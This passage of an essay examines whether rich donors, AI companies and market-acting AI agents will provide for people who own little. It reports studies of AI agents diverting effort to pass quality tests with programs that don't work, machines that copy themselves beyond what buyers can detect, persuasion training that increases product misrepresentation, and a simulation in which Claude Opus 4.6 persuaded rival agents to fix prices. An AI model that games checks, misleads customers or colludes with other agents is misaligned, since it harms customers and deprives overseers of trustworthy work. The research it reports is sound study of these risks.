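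Donors have not given a larger share of their income as they have become richer since the early 1960s, when they gave about half a per cent. So they have behaved more like the Anna who gives a fixed share than the Anna who gives away everything above a certain level. If aid grew in line with world output, a hundredfold rise in output would bring it to about $21 trillion, or $2,600 per person. Output would have to grow 580-fold before aid could provide $15,000 each. That would take about 24 years at a growth rate of 30 per cent a year, and more than two centuries at 3 per cent.

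Billionaires' gifts are much smaller than aid. The 50 biggest American donors gave $16 billion in 2024, according to *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, compared with a federal budget of almost $7 trillion. Shared among everyone alive, the gifts would be about $2 each. They equalled roughly 0.3 per cent of American billionaires' wealth, which Forbes estimated at $5.7 trillion that year.

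The total given each year depends heavily on a few people. It was $15 billion in 2017 and $8 billion in 2018, according to Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), and Bill Gates gave an average of $2.5 billion a year over that period. A single donor can do a lot about one disease but very little about general poverty because, as The Garden of Forking Paths notes, a billion dollars would be less than a dollar for each person in China.

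In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate at least half of their wealth. More than 250 donors have joined, but the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) notes that only a handful did so in 2024 and 2025. Some have withdrawn, and the investor Peter Thiel has said he urged signatories to do so. Kowitt, in *Era of Buffett-, Gates-style philanthropy is ending*, writes that many technology billionaires now think they will do more good through their space and AI companies than by fighting poverty and disease. Even if they are right about the technology, outsiders still need a way to get a share of what it produces.

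### What the founders of AI companies have promised

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, eight times the percentage Alexander mentions. They held most of that wealth in company shares they couldn't yet freely sell. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024 and said he would focus on technology that creates abundance. The Giving Pledge is not legally binding, and signatories can wait until they die to carry it out.

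Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, signed the pledge in 2012. In 2023 his foundation gave away about $237 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of his wealth. That was $421 million less than American tax rules required, though the foundation had another year to make up the shortfall. Gates has given much more of what he promised, since his foundation spent over $100 billion in its first 25 years.

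OpenAI built its promise into its structure by capping investors' profits, so that anything above the cap would go to the rest of the world. By 2025, when Drago and Laine wrote about it in The Intelligence Curse, the company was already trying to remove the cap. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a charitable foundation held about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and announced plans to spend $25 billion. The $25 billion is a very large sum for a charity, but it comes to about $3 for each person in the world.

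### Do the least caring people win?

Even if most rich people are fairly kind, the most powerful may not be typical of them. Suppose that 15 per cent of people are selfish, as in Fisman's general sample, and that selfishness makes a person 1.5 times as likely to win each promotion. Among people promoted five times, 57 per cent would be selfish. Nobody has shown that the advantage is this large. In a 2019 review of earlier research, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with psychopathic traits were only very slightly more likely to become leaders and were slightly worse at leading.

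AI systems face much harsher selection than human politicians do. Developers can train a model on millions of tasks and discard any version that does badly, so even a small disadvantage that a politician could survive might eliminate a trait. Christiano expects kindness to disappear under this kind of selection. But whether it does depends on the tasks, and companies also discard models that treat their customers badly.

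Concern for rank could make generous people hold back. Suppose two owners have 100 each. Both would happily give 1 to outsiders, but neither will give first because both hate to fall behind. If a tax took 1 from each, they would stay level and neither would mind much. Concern for rank can also encourage giving when donors compete to look generous, which is one purpose of a public pledge. This concern is most dangerous when owners want to stay above the outsiders, because every improvement in outsiders' lives then narrows a gap the owners want to keep.

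Kind people also attach conditions to their help. The Gates Foundation was for many years the second-largest funder of the World Health Organization, after the United States government. Third Bit (2026) argues that this gave it influence during the COVID-19 pandemic, including in debates over whether poor countries could ignore vaccine patents, although nobody had elected it. Soares's remark about the fish also describes how a powerful helper tends to pursue his own idea of what is good for others. The AI 2040 scenario reserves a tenth of the resources in space for people who behaved altruistically. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that people could easily fake altruism for such a prize, and that most would respond to permanent inequality by taking whatever they could.

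Powerful people also influence what governments do. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman thinks AI would have done limited damage in 1950s and 1960s America, which taxed the rich heavily. He expects it to do more harm today because a few billionaires have so much influence over policy. On this view, the average kindness of the rich matters less than the wishes of the few who spend the most on politics.

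### Could one generous owner provide for everyone?

Outsiders may not need most of the powerful to care. The table shows how much generous owners would have to give to provide everyone with $15,000 a year, depending on how much the economy has grown and how much of its income those owners receive.

| Growth in world output | Cost as a share of output | If donors receive 10% of all income, they must give | If donors receive 1% of all income, they must give |
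|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | More than they have | More than they have |
| 10-fold | 10% | 100% | More than they have |
| 100-fold | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

After thousandfold growth, a single owner with 1 per cent of the world's income could support everybody by giving away a tenth of that income each year. So Alexander's argument about Amodei works if growth is fast enough, prices stay low and at least one very rich person keeps a promise to give that much. Fisman's selfish 30 per cent would hardly matter, since the other 70 per cent could easily cover their share.

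However, a donor can provide food more easily than safety. One generous owner is enough to feed Clara, but she also needs everyone with an army to leave her alone. If the donor's rivals wanted the land under her house, the donor would have to outbid them or defend her, which could cost far more than $15,000 a year.

The donor would also have to keep his own wealth. *Against the permanent underclass* compares today's rich to the senators of ancient Rome. When the general Sulla took power, he seized the property of wealthy senators who had backed the other side and executed those he caught, partly because their wealth made them a threat. A new ruler who controlled advanced AI might treat independent fortunes the same way. An owner who fed billions of people would look especially dangerous, because those people would have good reason to side with him.

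## How do AI systems treat outsiders when they act in markets?

AI systems already sell goods, bargain and set prices for the people and companies that deploy them. None yet rules a territory, as the superintelligences Thompson imagines do, so researchers can only study smaller versions of the problem. The outsiders in these studies are mostly customers, workers, and people whose AI is weaker than the one they deal with. The powerful party is usually a company and its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agent's goals may also differ from the company's.

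### An agent with two goals

Suppose a software firm uses an AI agent to write programs that customers will buy, but the agent also pursues high scores on the firm's quality tests. It can use some of its computing capacity to write programs that pass the tests but don't work. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) whether market prices would limit this behavior.

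In his model, the agent divides its capacity between an amount a of useful work and an amount b of the unauthorised task. It cares about both the firm's profit and its own score. If it diverts any capacity at all, it chooses the split at which

m × (profit from a little more useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The right-hand side is the extra score from diverting a little more. ψ measures how much the agent values its score, and b₀ affects how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The term m on the left-hand side is the share of profit that the agent expects people to keep, allowing for the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output.

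If agents everywhere divert more capacity, useful AI work becomes scarce, so each extra unit of it adds more to profit. Firms would also hire fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages further raise the profit from each extra unit of useful AI work, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. With the values in Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity lowers wages by 13 per cent and raises the profit from an extra unit by 74 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if wages had stayed the same.

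Falling wages therefore restrain the agents partly at the workers' expense. The restraint also depends on the agents giving some weight to profit. An agent that pursued only its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

Shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that more diversion makes a shared disaster more likely, because one firm's agents can damage other firms' systems. The disaster destroys profits but not the agents' scores. An agent that expects the others to divert a lot therefore expects useful work to earn less, and diverts more itself.

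This can produce two stable outcomes. In an example where a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of output, agents may divert either about 3 per cent of their capacity, which puts the chance of disaster at 14 per cent, or about 87 per cent, which makes disaster almost certain. The agents have the same goals in both cases, and only their expectations of one another differ. A third equilibrium, at 35 per cent, is unstable because a small change in expectations would push the economy away from it. Pinter chose these numbers to show what is possible, not to make a prediction.

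Companies in the model also tend to install too much AI. Each company accounts for diversion by its own agents but ignores how its investment affects wages and shared risk. When they all expand, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more. In one example, the last bit of capacity companies install is worth only about 70 per cent of its cost to society, and people would be best off with 14 per cent less capacity.

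A second industry can reverse this result if, for example, the final product needs both software and devices. More AI capacity in the device industry means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then return some of their capacity to useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent. Adding capacity in devices slightly reduces diversion across the economy, so the device industry installs too little AI while the software industry installs too much. A tax on AI capacity would therefore do harm in devices, although it would help in software.

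Both results measure the welfare of a typical household that earns wages and owns shares in the firms, so they can't show whether people who own nothing would gain.

To estimate realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) about an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, that the chance of disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent a year, and that the bad outcome does not exist. This is only mildly reassuring, because the low diversion came mostly from the models' own answers rather than from the equations. One model put diversion at 2 per cent before allowing for shared risk, and the equations raised it only to 2.01 per cent. The AI models also described 36 scenarios, and in two of them disaster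 was more likely than not.

### When machines make copies of themselves

Pinter keeps the agents' goals fixed and asks how prices change their behaviour. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) lets the goals change, because machines with some goals multiply faster than others.

In one model, a machine's software determines how much of its output goes into copies of itself and how much becomes goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy, just enough to replace itself. If a software error produced a machine that made 1.1 copies, and nothing stopped it, it would have about 117 descendants after 50 rounds. People control the electricity throughout, so they could in principle cut off any machine's power.

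If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, prices keep machines from copying themselves too much. Nobody will pay for a machine that does, so its owner gives it too little electricity to multiply.

If buyers can't tell faulty machines from sound ones, the faulty ones spread. Becker's prejudiced employers lost money even if nobody noticed their prejudice, but the owner of a faulty machine may lose nothing, because he can sell the extra copies for as much as the consumer goods they replaced.

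Between these extremes, buyers see an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has made. Ely and Szentes prove that even when this signal is very accurate, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume. This happens because small amounts of extra copying are very hard to detect. Suppose a machine's extra copying speeds up its spread by the same percentage, while lower prices slow it by 20 times the square of that percentage. A machine that makes 10 per cent too many copies gains 10 per cent and loses 20 per cent, so it dies out, but one that makes 1 per cent too many gains 1 per cent and loses only 0.2 per cent, so it takes over.

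In this model, ordinary market forces keep self-promoting systems in check only if people understand AI completely, which nobody currently does. But the model leaves out most of what people do about faulty machines, such as repairing the software, banning a design or tracing a faulty machine's descendants. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find a similar argument, that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, unconvincing as it stands. They point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Dog breeding, for example, is less Darwinian than evolution in the wild because breeders decide which animals reproduce. AI companies likewise decide which models to copy and which to retire, although AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

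### Competing for customers, votes and attention

AI companies choose models partly by what sells, and people may buy things because of claims they can't check. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training models to win over an audience, using two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

In the sales test, a model wrote two pitches for the same real product. Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch and the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign messages for real candidates and with social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for harmful content.

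| Percentage of messages with the problem | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

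Harmful content became more common in nine cases out of ten. In one of them, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone did not appear in the product description. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

Most of these increases are small, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. It is also unclear whether dishonesty won customers. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its win rate in sales contests rose by only about half a percentage point. Some of the change may have come from the training process rather than from what customers liked. Small increases can still affect many people, because a company that sent a million of Llama's pitches would mislead customers about 3,000 more times than before training.

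The simulated customers couldn't check the material of a watch case, much as the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model can't see a slight fault in a machine. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, but a voter who believed a false campaign message might never learn that it was false.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Customers could send their own agents to deal with a company's agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another over real electronics, cars and houses. Both agents in a negotiation knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

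When DeepSeek-R1 negotiated for both buyer and seller, the buyer got an average discount of 6 per cent. Buyers who used a weaker model against it paid up to 2 per cent more, and sellers who did so received 7 to 14 per cent less, than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same position. These averages come from only 39 negotiations. The typical payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive houses must dominate the averages.

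The discount a shopper got depended more on the shop's agent than on the shopper's own. As a buyer, GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, got discounts that varied by 15 percentage points depending on the seller's agent. As a seller, it gave discounts that varied by less than 3 points depending on the buyer's agent. Paying for a better agent may help a customer less than finding a shop with a weaker one.

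Weak agents also made plain mistakes. The smaller of two Qwen models went over its user's budget in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and overspending was worst for users with the least to spend. Large budgets tended to make agents accept the first price they could afford, and some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried something similar with real people and goods. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, told the company's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

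Everyone in that market had the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three test markets in which the same people's agents bargained but nobody handed over any goods. In two of them, a random half of the participants had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus made about two more deals each. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so buyers and sellers with the weaker model each lost more than 10 per cent. The loss to buyers is much larger than Zhu and colleagues measured, perhaps because second-hand goods have no list price to bargain from.

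The participants hardly noticed, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so people with the weaker model could not make up for it with better instructions.

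Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that such gaps could become a new source of inequality. People may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. AI companies can offer cheap basic agents to attract users and charge more for better ones. People with little money may also depend more on their agents, because they can't afford a lawyer or an accountant when the agent does badly.

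Suppose an AI agent that costs $300 a year gets prices 2 per cent lower than a free one. A household that buys $50,000 worth of goods through it saves $1,000, for a net gain of $700. A household that buys $10,000 worth would save only $200, so it keeps the free agent and continues to pay the higher prices. It sees only the prices it is offered, so it never learns what richer customers paid. Even if it did, each overcharge would be too small to be worth a complaint.

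Agents could also help people who have never been able to afford expert advice. Sharp and colleagues suggest that a widely available agent could compare shops, spot deceptive prices and negotiate for its user. Several cheap agents working together can sometimes match a better one. Agents would make it much easier to switch sellers, because an agent could approach a hundred sellers in the time a person takes to visit one.

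Access to many offers helps customers only if their agents compare them. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, customers' agents could choose among offers from many businesses, but they strongly tended to accept the first one they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. Businesses competing for customers with such agents would invest in speed, and the customers would gain little.

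### Agreeing on prices

A good agent can't find a lower price if all the sellers charge the same high one. Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices high. Two programs, each setting the price of one firm's product, usually made 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while and then gradually raised it again. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. With four firms, the figure fell to 56 per cent, so adding competitors helped customers but did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

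Those programs had to practice for a very long time. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that agents based on GPT-4, told only to seek long-run profit, reached high prices much faster. Reminding the agents that a lower price would usually sell more goods brought prices down, though not to the competitive level. A company could therefore cause collusion by accident with an innocent-looking instruction, and a regulator would find no agreement to punish.

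Newer models have openly agreed on prices. Andon Labs runs a simulation in which AI models manage competing vending machines and can email one another. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded three rivals to fix their prices, including $3 for a bottle of water. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to make money. Its notes suggested that it knew it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real customers.

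If many firms used the same AI provider, the provider might not need anyone's agreement. Pinter considers a single controller that directs the agents of several firms in his model. Unlike a small agent, it takes into account that diverting capacity lowers wages for all the firms it serves, which makes diversion more attractive. But a disaster would also hurt all of those firms, which makes diversion less attractive. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore make the AI behave better or worse. Workers may lose out either way, because the controller benefits from low wages.

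### Sharing with people who have nothing to trade

Everyone in the bargaining tests had money or goods. A person with neither would depend on what an AI was willing to give away. Economists study this kind of giving with the dictator game, which the Dutch millionaires played. In it, one player decides how to split money with another.

In a 2024 study, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play this and several similar games. Its choices were generally more generous than those of human players. It behaved roughly as if the other player's money mattered as much as its own.

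Models that reason at length before answering may be less generous. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested OpenAI's models with a four-player game in which each player starts with 100 points. A player can keep the points or put them into a pool, where they are doubled and shared equally among all four. A player who contributes loses 50 points overall, and the other three gain 50 each. GPT-4o, which answers straight away, contributed 96 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the reasoning model o1.

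This fits Christiano's worry that kindness could disappear when developers train AI hard on other tasks. But o1 may just have treated the game as a maths problem, where the textbook answer is to keep the points. Neither model had anything to buy with its points, and no other player was in need. Both models are also old, and developers can train newer ones to share either more or less.

In real markets, AI agents usually handle someone else's money. A shopkeeper whose agent gave away food to people who couldn't pay would probably consider the agent faulty and replace it. An AI's generosity in a game is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat the poor when acting for a company. It might be better evidence of how an AI would behave if it owned property and answered to nobody, but no experiment has put a model in that position.

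### From simulations to real markets

Simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones. El and Zou checked their results with people only for sales pitches, and only for one of the two models. Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave their agents simple instructions, whereas a large shop would spend months improving the instructions for its own. Project Deal had real customers, but they were volunteers who worked together and would see one another again. Anthropic points out that companies might design their agents to capture other agents' attention or trick them into revealing information.

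Real markets have some protections for people that the simulations lacked. American law bans deceptive selling, and a company caught lying can lose a lawsuit and its reputation. The simulated sellers faced neither risk. Other companies also have a reason to expose a cheating rival, or to undercut a cartel from outside it.

The tests were also too short to show whether customers learn. Competition usually protects customers because those who get a bad deal eventually go elsewhere, but this may take months or years. To test whether this still works, a study would have to follow people with agents of different quality for a long time and tell some of them what others had paid. Publishing prices might be enough if the people who were told then switched to better agents or cheaper shops, but it would not help those who couldn't afford to switch.

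## What has competition among AI companies done for outsiders so far?

Competition among AI companies has so far affected most people as customers, and they have benefited. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them for free. In ChinaTalk's February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said that the cost of producing a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, something that costs a dollar today would cost about 6 cents in two years.

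### Cheaper, free and open AI

Competition explains only part of this. Amodei described the fall in costs as a trend in the technology, and a monopolist would have benefited from it too. Suppose an AI service costs $40 a year to supply to each user. A hundred people would use it if it were free, and each dollar added to the price would lose one of them. A monopolist would earn the most by charging $70, which 30 people would pay. If the cost then fell to $10, the monopolist would charge $55 and have 45 users. Competing companies would have to charge about $10, and 90 people would use the service. Better technology helps in both cases, but competition doubles the number of users, and the real market is somewhere between the two.

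The newest models do not get cheaper in the same way, because companies have kept spending more to train better ones. A student who is happy with last year's quality benefits from falling prices every year, while a job applicant whose competitors all use the latest model may feel she has to pay for it.

A company might offer free access even without competitors. Serving one more user costs very little, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) notes in *AI and the Economy*, and a free basic version could attract people who may later pay for a better one.

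Some companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best are now Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Rivalry is probably much of the reason for these releases, since a company that is behind can attract developers and limit what the leaders charge by giving its model away. Open models also protect outsiders in a way that cheap subscriptions do not, because the company can't take back the copies people already have. But people still need a computer and electricity to run them, and each copy falls further behind the best models over time.

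### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of a leading model with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, a poor country. The trial ran in late 2025 in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that guides pupils mostly with questions and seldom gives them answers. For eight weeks, pupils in those classes worked with it in pairs during about half of their maths lessons, while teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions. Teachers in the other classes had received the same training but taught as usual.

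Pupils in the Gemini classes gained an extra 0.26 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. According to the report, this equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

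Stronger pupils gained the most. On the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. The LearnLM Team writes that new classroom tools often widen such gaps, and it does not expect better AI alone to close them. It suspects that low motivation and weak reading hold some pupils back.

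Classes were randomly assigned to get the tutor, so this trial is much stronger evidence that AI caused a benefit than any of the American job figures are that it caused a loss. But the trial can't show that competition caused the benefit. Google may have wanted to prove its tutor's worth before a competitor did, but these pupils were not customers choosing between products. They were in school partly because in 2018 their government began spending over a fifth of its budget on abolishing school fees, and Google and its partner then brought the tutor to them.

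### Workers' share of income

Falling AI costs also make workers easier to replace. If AI costs ten times as much as a person for a task and its cost falls fourfold a year, it becomes cheaper than the person in about 20 months.

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all income generated in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which calculates the share differently, put it at 52.8 per cent, also a record low. Companies' pre-tax domestic profits reached a record 13.2 per cent of income, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. In an economy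 of $33 trillion, that difference is worth about $1.4 trillion a year.

AI can't be responsible for most of the long decline in the workers' share. By the first measure, that share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970 and had been falling for half a century before workers began using chatbots. Economists blame cheap imports, weaker unions, the growth of very large firms and lower taxes on capital. Part of the fall is due to accounting, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their pay as business profits.

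Workers' share of income has fallen faster recently, and AI may have contributed in two ways. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told the newspaper that AI can do some of the work of highly paid people, so a computer science graduate might still find a job but at a lower salary. AI spending also brings huge profits to technology companies, which employ few people, and this lowers workers' share of income even if AI has not yet replaced anyone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

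The problem here may be too little competition. Jason Draho of the bank UBS thinks rivals could eventually cut into the profits of companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. That might not help workers, because cheaper chips would also make AI labour cheaper.

Output has grown, but workers' share of it has shrunk. Since the end of 2000, output per hour has risen by 66 per cent and hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, by 25 per cent. More recently, prices have been rising faster than pay, so many workers' pay now buys less than it did.

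### Office jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes this estimate, which the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and a group called RAISE US published in November. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

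The shortfall depends heavily on the trend. If growth had slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the shortfall would be about 0.8 million. The researchers say that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain some of it.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Employment in finance, information and business services peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so the decline began before AI could do much office work. These industries have kept increasing their output with fewer people, which could be due to automation or to companies overhiring and then letting their workforces shrink. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists both among the causes.

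Data on job advertisements show a closer link to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring entry-level workers first, but a company that had hired too many people might also start by taking on fewer beginners.

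These figures don't isolate the effect of competition, because a company with no competitors would also replace a worker if AI were cheaper. Competition makes it harder for a loyal employer to keep that worker, and in the layoff trap it leads firms to replace more people than their owners would like, but nobody can measure either effect from national totals.

### A model that only some could use

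Companies also decide who may use their strongest systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The organisations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

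Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

Outsiders may have been safer without access. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at once, criminals would have had it at the same time as the people defending hospitals and banks. Anyone who used software that the chosen organisations repaired also benefited. But a small firm that wrote its own programs had to wait for access, and it had no say in which organisations were chosen.

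Competition may have shortened the wait, since Anthropic had little to gain from withholding a model once competitors sold something similar. But the company had also added safeguards by June, which could also explain the timing of the release. By late November, Anthropic was again withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

### Anthropic delays its next model

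On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text and other data. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He promised a longer delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

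Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he gives the group's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is short because the company's other research continues during the delay.

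Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. If it did this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, Lifland's median estimate is that AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. This shorter wait would achieve more because it would recur with each new model.

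Tech Trenches is sceptical about the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing products that were ready. Even so, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but a major share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore does not show that investors reward restraint.

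### What one company can achieve alone

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected the decision had been right, though it was "not totally clear-cut".

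A company acting alone can delay the first dangerous system by no more than its lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead of the next. If it stops for six weeks, the first such system arrives six weeks later, but if it stops for six months, the system arrives only three months later because the rival builds it first. A company that is level with its rivals can't delay the first system at all, though it can still make its own system safer.

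Anthropic has similarly said that a pause by one company would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider process that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow progress everywhere at once. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in TheZvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

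Rivals can also weaken one another's safeguards. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, which paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI then released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Rodriguez also cites OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, which allow the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

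An agreement between companies would avoid these problems but might create others. Amodei has proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, with an exemption from the laws against cartels. But those laws protect customers, and companies could use meetings about slowing down to agree to keep prices high. It would also be difficult to check that everyone kept to the agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a better AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

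Competition can also spread good behaviour. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi likes this idea but suspects that some applicants name a practice just to fit in.

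This pressure works because AI companies compete hard for researchers, who can leave for a rival. The employees who signed the July letter have influence for the same reason. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI able to replace even the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company with such AI could ignore its researchers' wishes without losing anything it needed. The people best placed to restrain AI companies from inside could therefore be among the first to lose their influence.

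### Why good treatment now proves little

AI companies currently need customers' money and researchers' skills, so they would treat many people well even if they didn't care about them. Anna likewise fed Clara well while she wanted a worker at harvest time.

Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to care about its users or to want only their money. She thinks a caring company has a 95 per cent chance of offering cheap AI, and a purely selfish one a 90 per cent chance. If the company does offer cheap AI, her confidence that it cares should rise only from 50 to 51 per cent.

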